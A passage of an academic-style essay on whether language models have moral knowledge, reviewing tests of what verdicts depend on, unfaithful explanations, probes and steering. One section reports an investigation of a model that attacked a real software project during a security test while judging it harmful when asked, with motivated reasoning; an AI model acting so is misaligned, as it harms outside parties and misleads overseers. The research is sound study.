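Whether a model without feelings can have moral knowledge depends on the kind of sentimentalism. If judging an act wrong simply is feeling disapproval of it, such a model makes no moral judgements and so has no moral knowledge, not even the derivative kind. The model's competence would not refute this view, because a sentimentalist could say that it uses moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what people call right or wrong. But the sentimentalist would need an independent reason to say this, because otherwise no amount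 of good moral reasoning by a model could count against the theory.

Semler discusses Raffaele Rodogno's more moderate view that using "morally wrong" correctly requires knowing when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares someone without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light. She can sort objects by colour, but he thinks she cannot grasp how colours are connected with moods, because the connection depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that she still has the concept of red and could learn that people find blue calming, and even why. A model might similarly learn when guilt or anger is appropriate without feeling either. Even if Rodogno is right that the model would miss something, that seems to threaten its primary moral knowledge more than its derivative knowledge.

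A sentimentalist could also point out that models learned their moral vocabulary from people who have feelings, just as the blind woman depends on a device that sighted people designed. A competent model would then show that a system can use moral concepts without having emotions, but not that anyone could have developed those concepts without them.

Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, that models' moral judgements might depend on internal processes that work like emotions. Suppose researchers found a process in a model that worked like sympathy, and switching it off made the model's moral verdicts worse but did not affect its arithmetic. This would support sentimentalists who define emotions by what they do, but not those who define emotions by how they feel, because the process might involve no feeling.

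## Tests that change the case and watch the verdict

A model could have beliefs, moral concepts and even feelings, and still condemn the nephew for the wrong reason. Researchers can test what a verdict depends on by changing the case and seeing whether the verdict changes. The model should clear the nephew if he is honest, but still condemn him if the only change is the town where his aunt lives.

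### Why agreement is not enough

Most researchers have asked the simpler question of whether models agree with people. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluation papers and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 66 relied on a fixed set of cases. About half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts were based on those justifications.

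Agreement with people does not show whether a model responds to the grounds for a verdict, because a crude rule can agree with them too. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare moral judgement with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. We would not call a system good at mathematics just because it perfectly predicted people's answers, since it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

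In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. People often perform below their competence, for instance when they are tired and muddle a sentence they know how to form. The worry about models is that they perform better than their competence would suggest.

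Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the facsimile problem, the difficulty of distinguishing a model that reasons morally from one that imitates moral reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer gives. Collecting more good answers to familiar questions does not help, since a good imitation would also produce them.

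According to the UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, Haas and colleagues want researchers to write adversarial questions that are new to the models and designed to defeat guesswork. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that judged by surface resemblance might treat this case as ordinary incest.

Doing well on trick questions would rule out some kinds of imitation, but it would not show which features of a case the model was responding to. Haas and colleagues also want each test question to include both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details that researchers can change. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it is for a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the first kind of change and ignore the second.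 Researchers should also repeat each question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

### Two rates

Suppose researchers take some acts that a model has correctly condemned and write two altered copies of each description. In one copy they remove the ground, so that the act is no longer wrong. In the other they alter a detail that makes no moral difference. They can then work out two rates:

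- The *change rate* is how often the verdict changes when they remove the ground.
- The *hold rate* is how often the verdict stays the same when they alter the irrelevant detail.

A model that responds to grounds should score close to 100% on both. The change rate roughly measures sensitivity, in Nozick's sense, because it shows whether the model would still have condemned the act if the act had not been wrong.

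Two equally accurate systems can have very different rates. For example, two systems might judge the same 200 cases, half of them swindles and half harmless. System A responds to deceit for gain. It misses ten subtle swindles and condemns ten harmless bluffs at poker, so it gets 180 cases right. System B condemns any act that involves a relative and money. It misses ten swindles with victims outside the family and condemns ten honest loans between relatives, so it also gets 180 right.

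If the two systems miss different swindles, there are 80 that both of them condemn. The researchers write two copies of each of these. In one, the person asking for money is telling the truth. In the other, the lie remains but the victim is a friend instead of a relative. The invented results might look like this:

| | Accuracy on the 200 cases | Change rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (deceit for gain) | 90% | 76 of 80 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
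| System B (relative and money) | 90% | 0 of 80 (0%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |

System B condemns the honest requests because they still involve a relative and money, and it clears people who swindle their friends.

Neither rate is enough on its own. A system that condemned everything would have a perfect hold rate and a change rate of zero. One that tossed a coin would score about 50% on both. A simple way to combine the rates is to subtract how often the verdict changed for no good reason, which is 100% minus the hold rate, from the change rate. System A gets 95 − 10 = 85 points. The coin-tosser and the system that condemns everything both get zero, and System B gets −100 because it changes its verdict only when it shouldn't.

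### What can go wrong with such a test

An act may be wrong for more than one reason. For example, the nephew might also have threatened never to visit his aunt again unless she paid. If researchers remove only the lie, he still did wrong, so a model that still condemns him is correct, even though this lowers its change rate. Researchers can solve this problem by writing one version without the lie, one without the threat and one without either. A model that responds to both reasons should clear him only when both are removed.

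Removing a ground usually also removes words that signal it. Kilov and colleagues point out that the short vignettes in moral tests tend to use verbs such as "steal" and "lie", which immediately show what is at stake. A model that reacted only to the word "falsely" might have an excellent change rate on the nephew's case. Researchers can check for this by describing the lie without any such word. For example, a doctor tells the nephew on Friday that he is healthy, and on Monday the nephew tells his aunt that he needs an operation.

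As with the tests of Hills's abilities, the model may have met the case in training, so a correct verdict may just be recalled. Memorization can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that would judge an unfamiliar case correctly may mistake an altered case for the famous original and repeat the original's verdict.

The hardest problem is that deciding which details are irrelevant is itself a moral judgement. Few people think the day of the week affects whether fraud is wrong, but many think it is worse to betray a relative than a friend, a difference the researchers in the example above treated as irrelevant. That is a problem if the test is about how wrong the act was, but not if it is only about whether the act was wrong. Dancy would add that a detail that makes no difference in one case may matter in another, so no list of irrelevant details will work for every case.

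*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment that added consequentialist, emotional or relational context to moral scenarios. Nearly all the models became more willing to break a moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the consequentialist changes had the largest average effect. If the added context meant that breaking a promise would prevent a disaster, the models were right to shift. A 15-point shift could therefore be a fault or a sign of good judgement, and we can only decide which by making moral judgements about the cases ourselves.

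*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions, without comparing models with people. This reduces the need to agree on which verdicts are right. But a prejudiced person may be perfectly consistent, so a test of structure alone cannot show that a model responds to the right things.

### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues compared how models handled two kinds of vignette, rather than altering single cases. Some vignettes were tidy, and others mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. They gave each vignette to six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features, assess their importance, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgement and identify any further information it needed.

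For the first experiment, they took 12 vignettes from published research. In one, a doctor in a war zone has enough medicine to save either a child or an elderly patient. Ordinary people answered the same questions, and 590 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues used these choices to give each system a score, β, with the human answers at zero. The chance that an assessor prefers a system's answer to the human one is then

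1 / (1 + e^−β).

GPT-4o scored 0.33 at picking out the relevant features, which means assessors would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than people on this task, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 new vignettes based on an unpublished collection of real-life stories. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. This time, three models did significantly worse than people at picking out the features that mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, so assessors would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were about 45% and 47%. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. But no model differed significantly from people in explaining why the features mattered or in drawing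 a conclusion from them.

This result is a reason for caution about tests that use tidy cases, but it is weaker evidence about what models can do than it first appears, because the new vignettes were both unfamiliar and cluttered, unlike the old ones. Models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memory, because the details distracted them, or both. An experiment that added clutter to only some of the new vignettes could separate these explanations.

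The comparison also favored the humans, because Kilov and colleagues used only the best of the four to six human answers to each vignette. Moral philosophers, whose answers they selected in a similar way, did no better than the other people on any task. The assessors were members of the public, so the scores measure how good the answers seemed to them, and some assessors may have been judging style.

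### Adding a bad smell

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a hold rate. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. The stories described such things as a picnic, getting ready for work and a foul smell. The team removed extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief might reasonably excuse someone from their usual duties, but they admit they still cannot guarantee that every story is morally irrelevant.

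They placed these "distractors" before questions from three existing tests and gave them to four models, three of them small. In one test, the model chooses between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In the others, it judges what somebody else has done. Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule, and more disapproving of other people.

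The largest effect was on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024. In cases with a clearly better option, an unpleasant story reduced its average probability of choosing that option by more than 30 percentage points. However, every kind of story made this model do worse, including the pleasant ones. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most a little over 10 points in any model. So most of the 30-point fall seems to have come from putting any story before the question, rather than from its emotional content.

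GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models, was much steadier. The stories had no significant effect on how it judged other people, though unpleasant ones made it somewhat less likely to choose the better action in the clear cases. Pictures had little effect on the two small models that Shaw and colleagues tested with them. The largest average fall was only 1.14 points from the version without a picture.

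Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. The reasoning of one small model, Qwen3 4B, may partly explain why. After a story about an untidy roommate, it considered that the user might be in a bad mood and so might behave differently. It was predicting what a person would do, although it had been asked what to do.

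Such things affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. In another, a disgusting smell reduced people's support for gay marriage. Critics dispute the validity of this kind of research, and none of these experiments used the stories and questions given to the models, so we cannot say whether people or models are steadier. But if a bad smell can change a person's verdict, an occasional change in a model's verdict cannot show that the model has no moral knowledge, unless we would conclude the same about people. It is more reasonable to conclude that a person's or a model's verdict is not safe if something as irrelevant as a smell could easily have reversed it.

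*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on seven models that put the emotion inside the case. The researchers wrote two new versions of each situation, one with a positive emotional state and one with a negative one, and kept the act the same. Positive emotions led the models to judge acts more acceptable, and negative emotions led them to judge acts less acceptable. These shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts.

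Some of these reversals may not have been mistakes, because an emotion can be part of what makes an act wrong. On Zangwill's account, what Caligula did may have been bad partly because he enjoyed causing pain, so a version in which he felt sick about it would be a different case morally. But positive emotions generally led the models to judge acts more acceptable, which suggests a cruder process. If their verdicts had reflected how pleasure bears on cruelty, they should have judged a cruel act less acceptable when the person enjoyed it. According to one psychological theory, people take similar short cuts and often treat how they feel as evidence about what they are judging.

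### Changing the wording

A change in a model's verdict is hard to defend as moral judgement if only the layout of the question has changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested for such changes with the "Moral Machine" dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. They asked the same questions in 16 ways, for example by reversing the order of the options, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", or rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question. The table shows how often, on average, four models departed from their original answer, and how often they gave the same answer all 16 times.

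| Model | Answer changed, "Case" labels | Answer changed, letter labels | Same answer all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

The last column makes the best model look worse than it was. If a model changed its answer one time in five for each of the 15 rewordings, independently, it would give the same answer every time in only 0.8^15, or about 3.5%, of cases. Llama 3.1 70B kept its answer roughly 80% of the time for a typical rewording, and it gave the same answer every time in more than 3.5% of cases. Keeping the same answer 80% of the time is still poor when the rewording has no bearing on the question.

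Some changes in verdict may not matter morally. Oh and Demberg also looked at pairs of options that differed in only one respect. Llama 3.1 70B's answers changed 16% of the time on average when the difference was whether the victims were people or pets, and 70% of the time when it was whether they were men or women. If neither sex has a stronger claim to be saved, a model that has to choose may as well go by the option's label. When one option spared everyone, the models chose well across the different wordings. Their answers were unstable mostly on dilemmas, where thoughtful people also disagree.

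Oh and Demberg also found that a carelessly designed test can make a preference for a label look like a moral principle. In an earlier researcher's collection of dilemmas, choosing "Case 1" meant favouring the larger group three times out of four, so a model that only preferred the words "Case 1" would have seemed to favour saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg balanced the collection, some models chose more or less at random on several of the dimensions.

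The way a survey presents its options can also sway people, but Oh and Demberg cite research in which models changed their answers in response to typing errors and scrambled letters, which people tend to ignore. Someone who would save five people instead of one does not normally change their mind because the options are relabelled A and B.

#### A preference for "no"

Another superficial feature of a question is whether its answer is "yes" or "no". Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes four studies of this by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In the first, they gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In later studies, they reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and used everyday problems based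 on a Reddit forum.

The models tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether it was wrong for the nephew to take the money and when asked whether it was all right. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in the Reddit problems, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the "yes" and "no" versions, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Even the most consistent model's gap was about twice as large as people's.

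The models also favoured doing nothing. They chose to help others about half the time when helping required a change of course, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before. People chose to help about half the time in both versions. This is less clearly a mistake, because many philosophers think doing harm is morally different from allowing it. Still, that distinction can hardly explain why a model would almost always recommend a sacrifice if it meant staying in a job and only half the time if it meant leaving one.

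In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The purely pretrained version did not, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. So these biases seem to come from feedback training, not from human-written text. This complicates the idea that feedback brings out a model's best moral judgement. People who compare two answers can see which sounds more responsible, but not what the model would have answered if the question had been reversed.

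### Whether newer models do better

Kilov, Shaw, Oh, Cheung and their colleagues all tested models released in 2025 or earlier. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the exact figures are out of date, and some findings are more likely than others to still hold.

The effects of incidental emotion are probably smaller now. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports that more capable models were less susceptible, and Shaw and colleagues found little effect on GPT-4.1. Reasoning also helped, and models now do much more of it. Size alone helped less reliably, since Shaw and colleagues found that in some families the larger models were more sensitive. Sensitivity to labels and layout has probably declined too, because Llama 3.1 70B was already much steadier than the smaller models. But most people ignore changes to labels and layout, and to match them a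 frontier model would need to keep the same verdict very close to 100% of the time.

The preference for "no" is less likely to disappear as models become more capable, because it seems to come from what feedback rewards. Developers could remove it, but they first have to test for it by asking each question both ways. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the bias into four parts: stance, position, word and verdict. This is useful because a bias toward the word "no" needs a different remedy from a bias toward disapproval.

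It is hardest to say whether models still miss relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 already picked out the relevant facts about as well as people did, so not all models had this weakness. But even the cluttered vignettes in that experiment were short texts, written by people who knew that something in the story mattered. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper among the 69 that gave models a raw stream of information, and they recommend testing models on the long records that AI agents produce as they work. In such a record, the nephew's lie might be one email among thousands, with nobody asking whether he had done anything wrong.

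## Tests of the reasons models give and of what happens inside them

Researchers can change a case to see what a model's verdict depends on. They can also read the reasons the model writes out and examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, but both kinds of evidence are easy to misread. A model might give excellent reasons that had no effect on its verdict, and its internal activity might carry information about the nephew's lie that the model never uses.

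### Whether the reasons are good

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, tests models' moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. The model has to act for itself in about 40% of them and advises somebody else in the rest. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics for scoring responses. Each rubric lists at least 20 things that good reasoning would include or avoid, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model decides which of these criteria a response meets.

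The score is roughly the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria the response handles correctly. Suppose a rubric for the nephew's case had only three criteria: noticing that his aunt gave him the money because of a false belief (+3), considering whether he should repay her (+2), and advising him to hide what he did (−3). A response that did the first, omitted the second and avoided the third would get 6 points out of 8, or 75%.

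The rubrics are meant to reward good reasoning whichever verdict it supports. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. So a high score is evidence that a model reasons well, but not that its verdict is true.

Chiu and colleagues scored the "thinking traces" of 14 models, which are the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Some developers release only a summary of this reasoning. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Models that did well on tests of mathematics and coding were no more likely to do well here. Larger models did not do much better either, and in three of the five model families compared, the smallest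 model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write out more of their steps and so have more chances to meet a criterion, in which case the score partly measures how much a model writes down.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results make models look worse than they are. A good answer to a moral question does not have to mention everything relevant, so an omission does not show that the model failed to recognize the point. They therefore gave models the experts' task of writing a rubric. For 100 of the dilemmas, they measured how much of the content of the expert's rubric also appeared in the model's. The table compares this overlap with the scores of the same models' ordinary answers.

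| Model | Expert content in the model's rubric | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three large models can clearly identify what experts consider relevant. But the four small ones, which are old and weak by current standards, wrote rubrics almost as well. Their ordinary answers scored about 15 percentage points below those of the large models on average, but their rubrics scored less than 3 points below, and Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

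Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have much moral knowledge but are worse at organising it into an answer. I think it is at least as likely that listing considerations is a weak sign of grasping them. Many dilemmas involve honesty, possible harm and other people's wishes, so a long list that mentions all of these will often overlap with an expert's. Ned could repeat that the nephew deceived his aunt for money, and would have put this on his list too, but he still thought that Martin had done nothing wrong.

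Zhu and Lazar compared the experts' rubrics with those of 11 models on the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's. Of the models' extra points, 2,559 were about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. These points are good advice for almost any dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count them as moral considerations. The models and experts had about the same number of extra points about consequences, but the models had many more about deception or manipulation (185, compared with the experts' 23).

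Zhu and Lazar also think that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, without favouring one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and, together with Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewrote 44% of them. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Each model gained about 17 to 21 points, so the rewriting does not seem to have favoured the two models that did it.

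Some of this increase probably corrects a fault in the rubrics, since a response should not lose marks for reaching a sensible conclusion through different reasoning. But general criteria are also easier to satisfy. Zhu and Lazar note that some of the experts' criteria required a response to identify a consideration and also explain how it affected the overall reasoning. For the nephew, the strict version might be "explains that his aunt's false belief means she did not freely agree to the gift", and the general version "considers the aunt's point of view". Only the strict version tests whether a model understands why the lie matters. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%, which suggests that the new rubrics are too easy to show much about grasp.

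Zhu and Lazar point out that, without a human comparison, a score of 60% on this test could be better or worse than a person's. The closest thing to a human comparison is the check on opposite conclusions, in which experts wrote about 500 words on each dilemma and still fell well short of a perfect score.

Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Such ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, who may be persuaded by a false verdict or by reasons that played no part in producing the verdict.

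Models can also produce good reasons on request. For a second set of 150 cases, Chiu and colleagues told models to reason according to one of five moral theories. The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian reasoning and 64.8% on utilitarian reasoning, and scored somewhat lower on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and on a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement (56.7%). A philosophy student can also reason from an assigned theory, and her essay on Kant would not show why she thinks the nephew did wrong.

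### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* accused models of "moral ventriloquism", meaning that they have learned to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that such talk normally reflects. For evidence, Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six familiar dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Another model then sorted more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest in the first two stages, social expectations and rules in the next two, and abstract principles in the last two.

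The judge placed 86% of the responses in the last two stages, where Kasat and colleagues put only about 20% of people. The models' average stage ranged only from 5.28, for a dilemma about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem. Asking the models to think step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues think a system that really reasoned about these dilemmas would have responded to the differences between them.

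This argument seems weak to me. A good moral philosopher would probably appeal to principles in all six cases, and two responses at the same stage can still give different reasons, one about property and the other about a promise. It is also unclear why a model should repeat the stages of a human childhood. A model trained on the writings of adults might start with their principles, just as someone who learns French from novels may learn literary words before everyday ones.

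A second finding bears more directly on whether the reasons produce the verdict. Some models justified their choices by appeal to high principles but chose options that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in two large models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. In most models the justification fitted the choice fairly well. One difficulty with the method is that Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not by which option they chose. Someone might refuse to steal food because they fear prison or because they respect property, so refusing does not obviously belong to any particular stage.

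Kasat and colleagues say that their evidence about the models' language is direct, but that they would need evidence from inside the models to establish that no moral reasoning lies behind it. They also admit that their argument may be partly circular. Feedback training rewards the kind of language that Kohlberg's scheme ranks highest, so high scores may show only that the trainers' preferences match the scheme's ranking.

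#### Leaving out what made the difference

A better test is to change something that affects a model's answer and see whether its stated reasons mention it. Suppose a user adds to the nephew's story that she can't see what he did wrong, and the model's verdict changes from "wrong" to "fine". If the model's explanation mentions only the aunt's generosity, it omits the user's remark, which changed the verdict. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer, so this one is unfaithful.

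*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* cites two studies that found unfaithful explanations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's step-by-step explanations can systematically misrepresent what caused its answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the problem persisted in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Neither study was specifically about morality, and newer models may do better, but some of the moral experiments also suggest that models' explanations can be unfaithful. When the preference for "no" leads a model to give opposite verdicts on the nephew, citing only the lie cannot fully explain both verdicts.

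An incomplete explanation may still contain reasons that had some effect. A model produces each new word from all the text so far, so reasoning that it writes before a verdict can influence the verdict. Smolin and Wilder's experiment suggests that it often does. A researcher could test this for moral reasons by editing the reasoning before the model reaches a verdict, for example by changing "there was no operation" to "the operation was real", and then letting the model continue. An unchanged verdict would suggest that this step had no effect, although the verdict could also stay the same because the model detected that the new sentence contradicts the story.

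This test does not work when a model explains its verdict only after giving it, because the explanation cannot have helped produce the verdict. At best, the explanation accurately reports what did.

Chiu and colleagues made a rougher comparison between models' thinking traces and their final answers. Models with better traces tended to give better answers, with a correlation of 0.47 when the scores were corrected for length and 0.21 when they were not. With just 14 models, neither figure was statistically significant. Both figures also compare models' overall scores, so a model could do well on both traces and answers and still write reasoning that had little to do with its verdict in a particular case.

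### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

What a model does is further evidence about the role its judgements play. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project that summer, during a security test that was supposed to involve only a simulated network.

According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the investigators gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The model often said yes when asked, but it also often attacked when allowed to continue. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the number of attacks.

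Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The behavior therefore varies by model, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses with its generally released models.

This does not show that the model failed to know that the attack would do harm. If externalists about moral motivation are right, it could even have known that the attack was wrong, like Dishaw's hedge fund manager. But the manager has the wrongness of his plan in mind when he decides, and the model may not have been thinking about whether the attack was wrong. It said that the attack would be harmful when someone asked, but it may not have considered the question when nobody did, in which case it had no such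 judgement in mind to ignore.

The model's written reasoning is some evidence on this point. The model often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. AISI found no cases where it mistook a simulated target for a real one, and describes this pattern as "motivated reasoning". A model in a security test has some reason to expect simulated targets, so we should expect more mistakes in that direction. But the summary it received described the target as real, and it is suspicious that every mistake permitted what the model was already doing. In those cases, the model may have reached its conclusion first and then produced reasons to support it.

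### Reading moral concepts from a model's activity

Since a model's own account of its reasons may be unfaithful, researchers have also looked inside. When a model reads a story, it represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. We can call these numbers the model's activity. A linear probe is a simple test of what they contain. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is above zero and another if it is below:

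*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b* > 0

Here the *h*s are the model's activity, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers show the probe labelled examples and adjust the weights and the constant until it sorts them correctly. If the probe also sorts new examples correctly, the information was available in the activity. The weights also define a direction, and activity further along it gets a higher total. Researchers can compare two concepts by the angle between their directions.

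Reblitz-Richardson used this method to find distinct but overlapping patterns for six kinds of moral concern. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each concern. One sentence in each pair had moral content, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight, at every layer of three small pretrained models.

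In the smallest model, all six probes sorted every test sentence correctly at their best layer. With only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%, which is still better than guessing. The patterns also appeared early in training. The probes did no better than guessing at the start, but they were right 97% of the time after 5,000 steps. This is more evidence that pretraining alone gives models a good deal of moral structure.

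It is less clear what the probes found. They learned to distinguish sentences with moral content from neutral ones, not wrong acts from permissible ones. A probe for care and harm might respond equally to a story about a man who hurts a child and one about a nurse who comforts one. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that the moral sentences were more emotional than the neutral ones, so what the six patterns have in common might have more to do with emotion than with morality. No one has yet run the experiment that could settle this, which would use sentences that are emotional but not moral.

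Reblitz-Richardson then tried 300 dilemmas in which two kinds of concern conflict. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. If a model represents this dilemma as a combination of the two concerns, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane formed by the directions for care and authority. On average, the two relevant concerns accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for two unrelated concerns.

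So the models seem to register which concerns conflict. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself, before the model reaches a verdict. That may be so, but Reblitz-Richardson also found that style explained much of the difference between the two sets of directions, since the dilemmas were brief stories and the original sentences were plain statements.

#### Why a model may not use what a probe finds

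Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in a model. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank, but moving the needle by hand won't stop the engine. Reblitz-Richardson likewise says that moral probes alone cannot show whether a model uses what they detect.

A language model is likely to retain information that plays no part in its verdicts, because it has learned to predict all kinds of text. If the nephew's aunt lives in Leeds, a probe could probably read this from the model's activity, since a later sentence may mention the city again. The model may also represent the lie, since stories about lies often continue with someone finding out. Its verdict could still come from the crude rule that condemns anything involving a relative and a sum of money. A probe for deception would then work perfectly, even though deception had no influence on the verdict.

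### Changing a model's activity

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports the most extensive attempt to do this for moral concepts among the studies discussed here. Yu, Yi and colleagues studied the concepts of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models from four families. Half of the models were only pretrained, and the rest had further training.

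They first found a direction for each concept. For care, they took the model's average activity on stories about care and subtracted its average activity on contrasting stories, some about other moral concerns and some about mere breaches of convention. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same concepts. In the pretrained models, all 35 combinations of model and concept did better than chance, but the weakest did only slightly better. In those cases, a post labelled with the concept scored higher than a comparison post a little over 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

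Later training changed these patterns but did not create them. For example, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and made all five concepts less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. This fits with Kasat and colleagues' finding that models given general feedback training used a richer moral vocabulary than models tuned for writing code. The concepts may therefore come mostly from pretraining, and the ability to talk about them fluently mostly from feedback.

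To test whether the directions had any effect, Yu and colleagues used a method known as steering. While a model was answering a question, they added some amount of a concept's direction to its activity:

new activity = old activity + *α* × direction

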